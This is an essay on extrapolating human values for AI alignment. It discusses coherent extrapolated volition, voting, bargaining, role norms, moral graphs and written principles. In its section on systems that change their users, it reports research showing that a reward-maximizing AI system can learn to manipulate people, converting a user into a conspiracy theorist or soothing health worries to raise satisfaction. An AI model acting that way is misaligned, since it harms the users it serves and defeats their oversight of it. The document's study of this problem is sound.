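| The novel | Perhaps not | No | Not if she knows the result |
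| The bliss machine | Probably, if it can attach bliss to anything | No | Not if she values more than pleasure |
| Huck's journey with Jim | Perhaps not | No | No |

The novel and Huck's journey have nearly the same answers, yet most readers would call the journey an insight and many would call the novel a corruption, perhaps only because they prefer kindness to egoism. A subjectivist can't rely on that preference, so he has to look for the difference in the people themselves. Huck was already fond of Jim, and the journey gave him more to be fond of. The novel might likewise appeal to an altruist's long-neglected wish for a life of her own, in which case it isn't obviously a corruption. If it only wore down her concern for others, without appealing to anything else she cared about, she would have a better reason to avoid it.

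Imperfect tests can still help. Suppose a friend examines Nora's conclusions at the end of her month and holds her to today's choice, worth 6, if he suspects manipulation. He blocks 80 percent of bad conclusions and 20 percent of good ones. A good month is then worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 6 = 9.2 on average, and a bad one is worth 0.8 × 6 − 0.2 × 15 = 1.8. Reflecting is now better than acting at once if *p* is below about 0.43, instead of 0.16. But if *p* is below about 0.045, Nora would do better without him, because she would lose more from the good conclusions he blocks than she would gain from the bad ones he blocks. If he blocked half of the good conclusions and half of the bad ones, the threshold would still be 0.16. He helps only if he can tell the two apart better than chance, and if the changed Nora will let him stop her.

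### How much people want to become more moral

Many philosophers who write about extrapolation suppose that people would like to be better than they are. In *Do People Want to Be More Moral?*, Sun and Goodwin (2020) asked 800 people to rate their own traits and say how much more or less of each they wanted. They also asked 958 people who knew the participants well the same questions about them. Both groups were less interested in changing moral traits, such as honesty and compassion, than in changing traits like anxiety and productiveness. This was still true after Sun and Goodwin accounted for how much of each trait the participants already had.

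The participants' priorities show the difference more clearly. Reynolds (2020), in *When deciding how to improve our personalities, moral character is not a priority*, reports the share of one group who put each of these changes among their top three:

| Desired change | Share |
|---|---|
| Less anxious | 48% |
| Less depressed | 44% |
| More compassionate | 9% |
| More moral in general | 3% |

Participants were choosing from 21 possible goals, so any one goal could easily miss the top three. Most of them were also psychology students, according to Schwitzgebel's *I'm Morally Good Enough Already, Thanks!* (2019). He takes the results to support his view that most people aim to be about as moral as those around them. He also notes that participants' ratings of their own general morality had correlations of only 0.15 and 0.10, in the two samples, with ratings from people who knew them, compared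 with 0.5 to 0.7 for most nonmoral traits. If people are this unsure of how moral they are, their satisfaction with their morality doesn't mean much.

*What's In It for Me?* (2025) reports four later studies in Britain that tested several explanations. The results counted against the idea that people think moral traits are harder to change. According to London Business School's summary, the researchers, Berman and Sun, concluded that people think they are already highly moral and mainly want to improve traits that they expect to help them reach their goals or, to a lesser extent, make them happier from day to day.

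When researchers ask in other ways, people do say they want some moral improvement, though they may still want it less than they want to be less anxious. Hannikainen, Hudson and colleagues (2020) followed people for 15 weeks and found that most of them wanted to become more empathetic, especially by getting better at seeing things from other people's perspectives. In *How and Why People Want to Be More Moral*, 1,818 participants each described one change that would make them more moral, most often one involving compassion.

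An extrapolator who relied on these wishes might therefore produce a calmer and more productive person who was only slightly kinder. He would also learn little from them about changing people's values, because participants who wanted to be more honest were judging themselves by standards they already held. If the pacifist said he wanted to be much more moral, he could mean that he wanted to be a better pacifist. None of these studies asked people whether they wanted different moral standards or would accept a process that might give them some.

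### Between keeping everything and risking everything

Few people would want to freeze all their values or expose all of them to any influence. A person can protect a few and leave the rest open, as some constitutions make certain clauses harder to amend. The pacifist could refuse anything likely to make him kill, but read whatever he liked about art, property and God. But he has to choose what to protect before he has reflected, and people often feel surest of values they would be better off without. Huck, for example, might have protected the conscience that told him to turn Jim in. Protected values also need interpretation. If the pacifist has to decide whether turning off a dying man's ventilator is killing, his answer will partly determine what his pacifism forbids.

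Changing slowly gives a person time to notice mistakes, but small changes can still add up to a large one, as they may have for Clara. If a woman lets the weight she gives to honesty fall by no more than 5 percent a year, it can drop to about 36 percent of its original level in twenty years. She could set a limit based on where she began. For example, if the weight ever fell below 80 percent of its original level, which could happen in the fifth year, she would stop and ask an old friend how she had changed. This limit would also delay a change for the better, so it makes most sense for values she has good independent reasons to trust.

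Keeping changes reversible has a similar appeal. Someone can try a vegetarian diet for a month or attend a church for a season before committing herself. She can't try having a child in this way. Nor can the pacifist try his pill, even if there is an antidote, because after taking the pill he would no longer want the antidote. For this purpose, a change is reversible only if the changed person would be willing to reverse it, or if someone else has the authority to do so. The Russian gave his wife that authority, but only to protect the ideals he already had. He could instead have asked her to wait a year after his change of heart, hear his reasons, and then decide.

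Some people value change for its own sake. *Preference conditional on circumstances and past preference satisfaction* gives the example of someone who wants oranges only because he has been eating apples all week. He might have a meta-preference for being free to follow his tastes as they vary, or a more general wish for variety and exploration. An extrapolator who fixed his tastes as they were on Monday would be wrong about what he wants by Friday. People can value moral growth in the same way. A woman may hope that in thirty years she will care about things she can't yet appreciate, and be disappointed if she never does.

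Such a wish should count, but only with limited weight, like any other preference. Suppose Nora values growth enough to add 1 to the result of her month if it leads her to a better choice. The good outcome is then worth 11, and the highest acceptable risk rises from 0.16 to about 0.19. If she valued change of any kind, she would add 1 to the bad outcome too, and the limit would be 0.20. Someone who wanted change badly enough would accept almost any risk, and might even take the pacifist's pill. Most people who say they want to grow would not, because their idea of growth doesn't include killing people.

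## Incomplete and divergent extrapolations

Even if Nora settles how much change she is willing to risk, there may be no single set of values that she would hold at the end of the month. An extrapolator will find no answer to some questions and several conflicting answers to others. He still has to do something, even if it is only to leave her alone.

### No view, a vague view and several endpoints

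Nora has no view on whether a grudge should lapse when the other person changes jobs. The question has never come up, and nothing else she believes bears on it. She has a vague view about how long a grudge should last. She thinks a week is fine and ten years is too long, but no particular day marks the limit, and more questioning wouldn't reveal one. She would have a definite view on whether to forgive her colleague after a month with her aunt, and a different one after a month with the therapist.

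If Nora has no view, the extrapolator can ask her and let her form one, though how he asks may influence what she decides. If her view is vague, he can act on the clear cases and not worry much about the rest, since it hardly matters whether the grudge ends in its fifth or sixth month. Divergent endpoints are harder, because each later Nora would be sure of her answer and think the other one had gone wrong.

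In *The "Moral Uncertainty" Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, Lukas Gloor calls a person's values "under-defined" if even all the facts about her would not determine which values are hers. She might remain undecided even when fully informed, or slight differences in how she reflected might lead her to confident but very different conclusions. Gloor thinks that values can be under-defined to different degrees and that this is often harmless, because settling the open questions would not change what the person does.

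### Acting where the extrapolations agree

Suppose Nora has four options:

- A: ask her colleague privately to correct the record.
- B: let the matter go.
- C: make a formal complaint to the director.
- D: sabotage his next project.

The extrapolator works out how she would rank them after a month alone, a month with her aunt and a month with the therapist.

| Month spent | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
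|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | A | B | C | D |
| With her aunt | B | A | C | D |
| With the therapist | A | C | B | D |

All three later Noras prefer A to C and rank D last. The extrapolator can therefore rule out C and D without deciding which Nora to trust. The Noras disagree about A and B, so he leaves both open.

Coherent extrapolated volition treats disagreements between people this way, and Yudkowsky meant the same policy to apply to one person. If someone's reflection could reach any of several conclusions, he wrote, the AI system should "hold satisficing avenues open, not try to decide itself". Satisficing avenues are good enough, though perhaps not the best.

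The policy can go wrong when choices come one after another. The later Noras disagree about A and B, and also about B and C, and C is ruled out only because they all rank A above it. The extrapolator is therefore allowed to give up A for B, and it seems he is then allowed to give up B for C. But that would leave him with an option they all consider worse than the one he started with. He can avoid this by remembering the options he has turned down and never accepting anything that all the later Noras rank below one of them.

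Leaving A and B open isn't neutral either, because if nobody acts, the matter drops, which is option B. A policy of acting only on agreement favors whatever happens by default, and here the default suits the Nora who stayed with her aunt.

The result depends largely on which extrapolations the extrapolator includes. If he leaves out the month with the aunt, the other two Noras both put A first, and nothing remains undecided. If he keeps that month and adds one with the friends who call her a pushover, and the resulting Nora ranks the options D, C, A, B, the four Noras agree on nothing. Adding extrapolations can never increase the number of points they all agree on, so someone who wants a definite answer has a reason to exclude the ones that disagree with the rest.

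Arbital suggests that if extrapolated wishes disagree about everything, even about whether to avoid being killed, the designers have probably chosen a silly way of extrapolating. Such disagreement is a sensible reason to look for a mistake. But if a designer kept revising his method until Nora's later selves agreed, their agreement would reflect his revisions more than her values. He needs grounds for excluding an extrapolation other than the disagreement it causes, such as that it relied on a falsehood. Those grounds are standards for reflection, and he needs a source for them too.

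### Voting and bargaining

A vote would produce an answer even without unanimity. Suppose the extrapolator simulates a hundred slightly different months. Nora ends up with the ranking from her month alone in 20 of them, the aunt's ranking in 52 and the therapist's in 28. He could hold a straight vote between A and B. He could also award 3 points for a first place, 2 for a second, 1 for a third and 0 for a last.

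| Rule | A | B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight vote between A and B | 48 | 52 | B |
| Points, with all four options | 248 | 224 | A |
| Points (2, 1, 0), with C removed | 148 | 152 | B |

A wins on points because 28 of the Noras rank C between A and B, which widens A's lead over B in their rankings. Yet all hundred agree that C is worse than A, so it is odd that including C changes the winner.

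The Noras could vote on the voting rule. The 52 who want B would choose the straight vote and the 48 who want A would choose points, so a simple majority would adopt the straight vote and then B. If changing the rule required a two-thirds majority, whichever rule the extrapolator started with would stay. The extrapolator also partly determined the 52–48 split when he decided how many of the simulated months to set in the aunt's house.

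Gloor makes a related point about using a parliament like Bostrom's to combine moral views. A parliament is a way of handling uncertainty for someone who thinks one view is correct but doesn't know which. Gloor regards it as an ad hoc remedy for indecision if the person instead believes that several views are equally defensible.

Bargaining has an advantage over voting because each side can give way on what it cares less about. If the aunt's Nora mainly wants to avoid humiliating anyone, and the therapist's Nora mainly wants the record corrected, a private correction gives both of them most of what they want. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse describe similar deals on a very large scale. People with ordinary tastes might take the Milky Way and leave all other galaxies to utilitarians who want to maximize well-being, and both groups would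 get nearly everything they wanted. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect smaller gains between views that value the same things but want to use them differently. For example, two people who want all worship to go to different gods have less to trade with each other than either has with an environmentalist.

A bargain also depends on what happens if the talks fail. Suppose 99 people in 100 would create a world worth 1 to one another, while the last would create a hell worth −100 to everyone else. If failure means that a random person takes charge, each of the 99 can expect

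0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01.

An empty world, worth 0, would be better for them than that. So the last person can demand everything in return for doing no harm. According to Arbital, Thomas Cederborg raised this objection, and Yudkowsky agrees there that it rules out a random dictator as the starting point. In *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* (2025), Cederborg argues more broadly that the problem is inherent in building an AI system to do what a group wants.

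Other starting points avoid this result, but each favors someone. The outcome also depends on when people bargain. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that people who would be content with modest comforts might get most of what they want by bargaining today. Once they were very rich, they might want more and more of the resources that everyone else wants, and the same procedure would satisfy them less.

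### What it costs to wait

The extrapolator could protect Nora's ability to choose later instead of combining the rankings. *Reminder*, a forum post about unsolved moral questions, describes a version of this in which AI systems keep people safe, gather resources for them and let them work out their own values. The post notes that this suits people who know they are uncertain and want to reflect, and raises the question of what to do about everyone else. If Clara were given safety and money, for example, she would probably go straight back to her community with both.

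Waiting is worthwhile only if it is likely to help. Suppose A and B are each worth 10 to Nora if that is the one she would settle on and 6 if it isn't, and she thinks the two equally likely. Choosing now is worth 8 on average. Let *d* be the cost of waiting a month, and *q* the probability that the month leaves her as undecided as before. Waiting is then worth

10(1 − *q*) + 8*q* − *d* = 10 − 2*q* − *d*,

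so she should wait only if *d* is less than 2(1 − *q*). If she is sure to reach a view, she can accept any cost below 2. If the chance is even, the limit is 1, and if she will never settle, any delay is a loss.

Some options also close while others stay open. If the company deletes old drafts after ninety days, Nora will lose her evidence for A and C, and only B will be as easy as before. If Ben, who is torn between his father and the orchestra, puts off his decision until the orchestra gives his place to someone else, he will have stayed with his father without deciding to.

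### Making up one's mind

The philosopher Ruth Chang has a different account of cases like Ben's. She thinks two options can be "on a par", meaning that neither is better and yet they aren't equally good. If Ben's two futures were exactly equal, an extra $500 a year from the orchestra would make the orchestra the better choice, and it plainly wouldn't. Chang holds that when a person's existing reasons leave two options on a par, he can commit himself to one, and that his commitment gives him a new reason in its favor. Ben would then be partly making his values, not just discovering them.

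Drawing on Chang's work, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that hypothetical selves can't tell anyone what to value unless she chooses to let them. In a passage Gloor quotes, Carlsmith writes that "you must actively create yourself, often in the here and now." Gloor adds that postponing this self-creation doesn't avoid it. Anyone who plans a long reflection has to decide what to read first, whether to have company and when to stop. If she decides to trust whatever conclusion she reaches, she has made herself into someone who trusts that procedure more than her present convictions.

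Such a choice is arbitrary in one sense, because nothing Ben knew beforehand made the orchestra the correct choice. But a reason can count after the choice even if it didn't exist before. A couple who adopt a child may have had no reason to prefer her to the next child on the list, but a year later they have excellent reasons to look after her in particular. Carlsmith also observes that someone who makes this kind of choice isn't indifferent between the options, as a shopper is between two identical tins of soup.

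This defense works best when reflection has already removed the bad options. Commitment could make A or B the right choice for Nora, but on Chang's view it couldn't do the same for D, because her other reasons count against D. Carlsmith is more permissive. He describes a friend who worried that his idealized self might resemble Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, and argues that the friend can reject that self even if every procedure leads to it. That result is reassuring in the friend's case, but the same argument would let a cruel man reject a kinder self that all his reflection led to. It also leaves less room for the mistakes that idealizing subjectivists wanted to explain.

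An extrapolator can't make the commitment for Ben. He could simulate Ben's decision and might find that Ben chooses the orchestra in 60 runs out of 100. But if Ben's values are not yet formed, this forecast of what Ben would do gives the extrapolator no reason to book the flight.

### The wager on reflection

Some people think it is safest to defer to reflection whether or not it converges. If all careful reflection leads to the same place, a person who sticks to her present opinions may miss it. If it doesn't, no endpoint is better than another, so she loses nothing by deferring.

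Gloor accepts this only for people without firm convictions. He compares morality to athletic fitness, which can mean a marathon runner's build or a sprinter's. A woman who has set her heart on marathons would lose something if a training program turned her into a sprinter, even if she knows that other athletes reasonably have other aims. Similarly, someone who has dedicated her life to one defensible moral view gives up something she cares about if she lets an unreliable process replace it. Gloor argues that this is the same kind of loss as missing a moral truth that everyone would accept, because in both cases she cares about a view she finds worth living by.

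Suppose Maya's present convictions give her a life worth 10 by her own standards. Reflection has probability *c* of leading her to something worth 15 that she would recognize as an improvement, and otherwise leads her to something worth only 2. Deferring to reflection is then worth 15*c* + 2(1 − *c*), which is more than 10 only if *c* is above about 0.62. If she had no convictions and her present course were worth 2, deferring would be better for any *c* above zero.

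So the claim that nothing is lost is false for Maya. But Gloor's reply protects any firm conviction, including Clara's very firm ones. He partly allows for this by noting that a person may wrongly think she has seen all the possibilities, and by advising most people against both complete openness and complete closure. Clara could, for example, keep her belief in generosity and reconsider who should get the money, if she were willing to treat those as separate questions.

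### Whether reflective people would agree

How much this matters depends on how far people's extrapolated values would differ. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that even under good conditions, most people probably wouldn't converge on the correct moral view and act on it. Much present agreement is about things like health and wealth, which are useful for almost any purpose, and it may not last once technology lets people pursue their final aims directly. Similar values may also move further apart the more they change, just as two people who start at the same spot must be close together after walking ten meters but may not be after a hundred miles.

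If there are moral truths that hold for everyone, MacAskill and Moorhouse expect them to seem strange, so people might learn them and not care. If there are none, people can differ in too many ways to converge. Even two utilitarians who want only to maximize pleasure would have to agree on which experiences are best and what sort of mind produces them most efficiently. AI advisers could correct factual errors, but people might pick advisers who share their outlook, as politicians do. MacAskill and Moorhouse also doubt a popular middle position, that humans would converge with one another but not with aliens or AI systems. Shared human preferences seem too weak to produce such exact agreement, so they think it more likely that almost nobody would converge or that many kinds of mind would.

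They set a demanding standard by asking whether people would agree closely enough on the best future to avoid losing most of its value. In Nora's case, that is like asking whether everyone would put A first. Agreement that D is worst is much easier to reach, and a policy of acting only on agreement could still act on that.

A 2026 debate on LessWrong was about how far even that agreement extends. In *Vladimir Putin’s CEV is probably not that bad*, Oliver Habryka applied coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) to a single ruler. He argued that autocrats do much of what they do to stay in power, and that a ruler who was secure, wise and well informed would have little reason to act that way. Such a man has friends and a sense of beauty, he argued, and would probably want a world full of flourishing people. He might torment particular enemies, but they would be few compared with everyone else.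 Habryka claimed only that this future would be much better than an empty one or one shaped by inhuman values, not that all minds converge.

Several commenters disagreed. One wrote that some people enjoy dominating others for its own sake, and that a zealot might still want sinners to suffer after losing his belief in God, because he has come to see it as justice. The same commenter thought a selfish ruler might care only about a small circle around himself, in which case the cruelty and the flourishing would be on a similar scale. Habryka put his confidence about Putin above 90 percent. A reply, *Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad*, guessed that 5 to 50 percent of people value the suffering of others for its own sake. Nobody had data, and the wide range reflects how uncertain the question is.

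The reply's more useful argument is that the order of changes matters. If Hitler had first gained a perfect knowledge of economics, sociology and psychology, he might have realized that Jews hadn't caused the things he blamed them for. If he had first gained the power to modify his own mind, he might have made his hatred permanent before he learned anything. One commenter answered that an extrapolation should include both orders and act only on what they have in common. But the two resulting Hitlers disagree about whether to persecute people, so this policy wouldn't settle that question. Requiring knowledge to come first would help, but the post points out that a biased man may misuse what he learns, and that making him less biased already means modifying his mind.

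## How designers of AI systems handle the regress

Someone has to choose the order in which an extrapolated person gains knowledge and the power to change himself. People who build AI systems routinely make smaller choices of this kind. The designer of a video recommender, for example, decides which of its users' wishes to count, and whether to count the ones they had before a year of watching or the ones they have after it.

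### Disagreement about methods

Suppose a hospital wants an AI system to assign its last intensive-care bed, and asks a hundred people who should get it. Fifty-five choose the sickest patient and 45 choose the youngest, but the 45 feel twice as strongly. A simple vote favors the sickest, while a vote weighted by strength of feeling favors the youngest, 90 to 55. The designers could ask the same people which method is fairer, but then they would need a method for combining those answers.

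Robinson thinks designers in this position should avoid arbitrary choices. She compares them to someone who is uncertain about morality and also about how to act under that uncertainty. Philosophers have proposed several points at which that person could stop the regress, but Robinson argues that all of these are either too arbitrary for designers or too difficult for them to implement. She proposes a different strategy, which she argues is better.

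Both faults could arise at the hospital. If the designers choose the simple vote because it is familiar, the 45 can fairly ask why familiarity should decide against them. Trammell's method is less arbitrary because it lets the scores converge, but the designers would have to find out how much credence people give to each rule at each level and put everyone's views on one scale. Tarsney's rule also requires a common scale, and the designers would have to tell people who reject the rule that it applies to them anyway.

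Arbitrariness matters more here than it did for Nora, because the patients had no say in where the designers stopped, while Nora has to live only with her own decision. But the designers also have a good reason to stop, because somebody else has to assign the beds until they finish. A somewhat arbitrary method may be acceptable if further deliberation would lead to deaths and people can reopen the question later.

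### When the system changes the user

Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that instruction and order her a burger. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar case to ask which of a person's changing preferences a system should satisfy. Alice resembles Parfit's young Russian, except that her assistant can help to change her mind. If its developers trained it to maximize her future satisfaction, it might learn to soothe her worries about her health, because that would satisfy her more than being urged to eat vegetables.

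In the standard model of reinforcement learning, a system takes actions and receives rewards according to a fixed rule. Carroll and colleagues let the rule change with a person's "cognitive state" θ, which covers her preferences, beliefs and moods. Each θ has its own reward function, *R*_θ, and the system's actions affect which θ she will have next. The same series of events can therefore earn different total rewards, depending on which θ's reward function is used.

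In one example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man named Bob. Bob would now score the first one at −100, but seeing it would turn him into a conspiracy theorist who scores each later one at 100. If doing nothing is worth 0, showing him two breaks even and showing him three earns −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. A system that maximizes the sum of Bob's evaluations, each made at the time he sees the theory, will convert him whenever it plans at least three steps ahead. Recommender systems that learn from clicks have roughly this objective.

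Scoring everything by Bob's initial preferences avoids this result, but only if he starts out uninterested in conspiracies. If he already believes in them, the system will keep him believing, and will convert him back if he loses interest. Serving someone's initial preferences can also make them miserable. Derek, an example Carroll and colleagues adapt from Parfit, wants above all to be a poet but would hate being one. A system that served his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there.

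The table lists the eight objectives they compare.

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person's at each moment | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final | The person's at the end | Ignores what earlier selves thought of the influence |
| Initial | The person's at the start | Can lock in early preferences |
| Natural shifts | The person's as it would have developed without the system | Gives up on helping people improve beyond that |
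| Constrained real-time | The person's at each moment, provided the system does not alter how it develops | Often permits only inaction |
| Myopic | The person's at the next step only | Less capable, and can still reward influence |
| Privileged | That of one version of the person, which the designers consider correct | The designers have to choose the version |
| Unambiguous desirability | Every version's, each of which must find the system at least as good as inaction | May permit only inaction |

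Carroll and colleagues count coherent extrapolated volition as a privileged objective. They propose the last objective in the table, which resembles the policy of acting only where Nora's extrapolated selves agree. In Bob's case it permits nothing, because his present self objects to every conspiracy theory.

Changing how far ahead a system plans doesn't remove the problem either. A system that looks only one step ahead has no reason to convert Bob, but it may show him clickbait, which pleases him today and makes him trust the system less tomorrow. A system that plans further ahead would avoid the clickbait but would convert him.

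Designers also can't tell from the mathematics which kinds of influence are good. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same numbers could fit a case in which the influence seems desirable. If Callard's music student hated her first class and loved all the later ones, her scores could look just like Bob's. Designers therefore need a judgment from outside the model. They can stick to help that every version of a person would accept, which favors inaction, or make contested decisions about which influences are acceptable. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic, because people generally manage, without a theory, to help friends whose preferences change.

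They also acknowledge that their model cannot directly represent meta-preferences. Its reward functions score what happens to a person, but not the change from one reward function to another. Alice's first request was partly about how her later wishes should count, so the model leaves out something she plainly said. Adding meta-preferences would make the model more realistic, but would also introduce all the conflicts between levels of preference.

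### Limits on influence

Later researchers have built on this model. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) moves from one user to a whole population, whose members differ and influence one another. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that AI systems will inevitably influence what people want, so designers should govern the path that people's preferences take. They divide preferences into four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, identity and abstract values. A system should try to improve a person's well-being, within five constraints:

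- Inner coherence: it may cause only limited conflict between her layers.
- Reflective endorsement: at the end of the period, she should not be too dissatisfied with how things went.
- Bounded influence: it may move her preferences only so far from where they would otherwise have gone.
- Epistemic integrity: it should not increase the factual errors that shape what she wants.
- Empowerment: the less certain it is about what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

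Kanwal and Tran call these constraints meta-preferences, but the designers impose them whether or not the user has such preferences. Someone whose well-paid job conflicts with her values might feel too comfortable in it and want a system to make her more troubled by the conflict. The first constraint could prevent the system from doing so.

The constraints partly complement one another. Clara's community would pass the second constraint, because she ends up grateful, but it would fail the fourth if it taught her that everyone outside is corrupt. The novel that turns altruists into egoists contains no falsehoods, so only the limit on influence would clearly count against it.

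That limit depends on a distance Δ(*t*) between a person's expected preferences at time *t* with the system and her expected preferences under some baseline. Each Δ(*t*) has to stay below a cap, and their sum has to stay within a budget. Oddly, this means a shift of 0.1 that lasts fifty weeks uses 5 units of the budget, as much as a shift of 0.5 that lasts ten weeks. If a tutoring program makes a student permanently more curious, that change keeps using up the budget long after the lessons end.

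The designers could avoid this by comparing the program with a human tutor who would have made her just as curious. Kanwal and Tran suggest such a baseline for education, and say that comparing with no intervention is unsuitable where a person's current path involves addiction or discrimination. But then designers make much of the judgment about good and bad influence when they choose the baseline. Kanwal and Tran leave that choice open, along with the thresholds, and present their five constraints as one possible set that reflects normative choices.

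### The norms of a role

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an AI system performing a particular task for someone should meet the standards appropriate to that task, and that a general-purpose assistant should meet the ideal of a good assistant. A pharmacist's role similarly settles most of what she should do for her customers, so she can serve them well without working out what they would value on reflection.

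They think developers already do this to some extent. Developers often train a language model by asking people to compare pairs of its answers. These raters usually judge which answer better meets a standard such as harmlessness, rather than which one they would want for themselves, so their choices are evidence about the standard.

This approach makes Alice's case easier. A good assistant would probably remind her of what she asked for earlier, check that she has changed her mind, and order the burger. It wouldn't have to decide which preference reflects the real Alice. People can agree on this response even if they disagree about whether she should eat burgers.

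They may still disagree about the role. Some would want the assistant to hold out for a day, because Alice asked for that when she was thinking ahead. Pharmacists have professional bodies and a long tradition to settle such questions, while AI assistants are new. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the people with a stake in a system to negotiate its standards. The negotiators will need rules, and could disagree about those, as the hospital's designers did. But they would only have to settle a few questions about a role, rather than separate questions about every user.

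### Asking which value is wiser

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) asked 500 Americans to compare values directly. The sample was representative of the country by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant picked one of three questions that someone might ask a chatbot. In one, a Christian girl considering an abortion asks what she should do.

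A chatbot built on the language model GPT-4 then interviewed the participants about what a good answer should take into account. If someone began with a slogan, the chatbot asked what they had paid attention to when making their own meaningful choices. It summarized the result on a card, which might recommend finding people with more life experience for the girl to consult. The interviews produced a card for 97 percent of participants.

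Each participant also read three short stories, written by GPT-4, about someone who moves from one value to another, and said whether that person had become wiser. Klingefjord and colleagues call a new value wiser if someone who has learned to choose by it no longer needs the old one, because the new value clarifies what was important about the old one or balances it with others. They linked two values wherever a majority agreed that the person had become wiser. The resulting "moral graph" had 85 values and 100 links.

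This method has no highest level. People only have to judge whether one step is an improvement, so Klingefjord and colleagues say the method needs no final justification. Nora might agree that setting the record straight without humiliating anyone is wiser than getting even or keeping quiet, without needing a theory of why.

To find the wisest values for a given situation, they used PageRank, an algorithm for ranking web pages. Suppose people judge value X wiser than six others, and Y wiser than X, but don't compare Y with anything else. Counting direct comparisons would put X first, with six wins to Y's one. In a simple version of PageRank, each value starts with one point and passes 85 percent of its total to the value that people judged wiser. X gets 1 + 6 × 0.85 = 6.1 points, and Y gets 1 + 0.85 × 6.1 = 6.19, so Y comes first. But if X had beaten seven others, X would come first, 6.95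 to 6.91, even though people judged Y wiser than X. Small technical choices can therefore change which value comes first.

About 89 percent of participants felt that the process represented them well. When they saw their own value in the graph, next to one that others had judged wiser and one that others had judged less wise, 89 percent thought its position was fair. There were also signs that the method can find expertise without anyone naming the experts. In 60 interviews, participants mentioned having had or considered an abortion, and the value they stated most often was "informed autonomy". That value rose toward the top of the PageRank results as more judgments came in, but slipped slightly when Klingefjord and colleagues counted direct votes.

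These figures show that people found the process fair, but not that the links are correct. GPT-4 wrote each story to make the change look like a plausible gain in wisdom. People in Hall and Johansson's experiment readily defended opinions they had never held, so some participants here may have been agreeing with a well-told story. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge this risk. Researchers could test for it by showing other people a story in which the same character changes in the opposite direction. If most of them also thought the character had become wiser, the link would be evidence of little more than GPT-4's skill as a writer.

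### Values written as text

Developers can also write down how they want a model to behave. In constitutional AI, a language model compares possible answers according to a list of written principles, and developers use its comparisons for training. OpenAI describes how its models should behave in a document called the Model Spec.

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Tan et al., 2025), which develops ideas behind the moral graph, argues that plain text is too loose for stating the principles a model should follow. Suppose a model is instructed to be helpful, and a student asks it for the answers to a take-home exam. It could give the answers, refuse so that the student learns, or explain the concepts and leave the rest to the student. The word "helpful" doesn't settle how helping relates to learning. The model therefore has to interpret the principle, and its training determines how, even if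 the developers think they ended the regress there.

Edelman and colleagues make a similar complaint about cleaned-up preferences. An economist who consults only fully informed preferences needs a standard for full information, and the preferences don't supply one. Edelman and colleagues recommend "thick models of value", which they compare to a grammar that restricts sentences. These models restrict what can count as a value or as an improvement in values, without saying which values to hold. A value might improve on another by correcting an omission in it, or on two conflicting values by explaining when each should come first. For example, someone torn between honesty and tact might decide that what matters is respect for the other person, which means being frank about a tumor and gentle about a haircut.

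They want institutions to use such models too. A company that runs a social network can reduce a person's desire for connection to a count of daily users, and its investors can then reduce that count to a revenue figure. If the company recorded what people meant by connection, compulsive scrolling would be harder to mistake for it.

The extra structure would help people see where they disagree, but it wouldn't settle every disagreement. Clara's teachers could say that devotion to the community corrects an omission in her love for her family, and somebody would have to judge whether anything was missing. Edelman and colleagues describe work on thick models as still mostly theoretical. Kanwal and Tran object that the proposal lacks mechanisms for producing the coherence it calls for.

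Vague text can be useful because a general principle can cover cases that nobody foresaw. National constitutions contain many such principles. But as Edelman and colleagues point out, the law also has precedents and procedures for interpreting them. A company could imitate this by publishing its decisions about hard cases and explaining how those decisions bear on later cases.

Members of the public can help write the text. In an exercise called collective constitutional AI, people proposed principles online and voted on one another's suggestions. The resulting principles included "The AI should be fun" and "The AI should always do the right thing." Almost anyone can support the second, because it doesn't define the right thing. Klingefjord and colleagues ran two similar exercises to compare with the moral graph, and participants rated the moral graph higher on every relevant question. The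 comparison would be more convincing if it came from a group that hadn't invented one of the methods.

### Who can change the stopping point

| Proposal | Where it stops | Who chose that level | Can the people affected revise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unambiguous desirability | Agreement among all versions of a person | Researchers | No, though any version's objection blocks an action |
| Constructive Alignment | Five limits on how preferences change | Researchers, with thresholds left to designers | No procedure given |
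| Role norms | Standards for a good assistant | Researchers, with the standards left to negotiation | Yes, if they take part in the negotiation |
| Moral graph | Judgments that one value is wiser than another | Researchers | They can add values and judgments, but not change the question or the scoring |
| Written principles | A text, as the model interprets it | The company | Only if the company consults them |

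Researchers or a company chose the level in every case. Designers would also make this choice in proposals that allow more revision, by fixing Armstrong's weighting formula, the core of Demski's learner and the first version of coherent extrapolated volition.

A right to revise the method is also less useful if the system has already changed the people who hold that right. Carroll and colleagues point out that once Bob's system has made him a conspiracy theorist, he may ask for more of the same. Asking him again every year what he wants might therefore fail to correct the system. Written principles could have a milder effect of this kind. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organization, MacAskill agreed that AI models' behavior will probably rub off on their users on a massive scale. If so, people asked to revise a company's principles may already have picked up some of them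 from its models.

Developers could reduce this problem by recording what people want before they start using a system, and by including non-users in reviews of the method. They could also make the method expire after a few years unless people renew it, so that it doesn't continue by default. These steps wouldn't show who is right when new and old users disagree, but they would at least reveal the disagreement.

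AI systems may eventually do some of the revising. Klingefjord and colleagues hope that a superintelligent system could add values and links to the moral graph, which people or weaker systems would then check. *A Regress Argument Concerning Autonomous Self-Correction in AI Agents* (2026) describes a difficulty for any system that corrects itself. Such a system has to assess its own performance, but the assessment can go wrong, and so can any check on it. The system could rely on outside feedback, treat some ability as basic, or accept imperfect correction, but each option has drawbacks.

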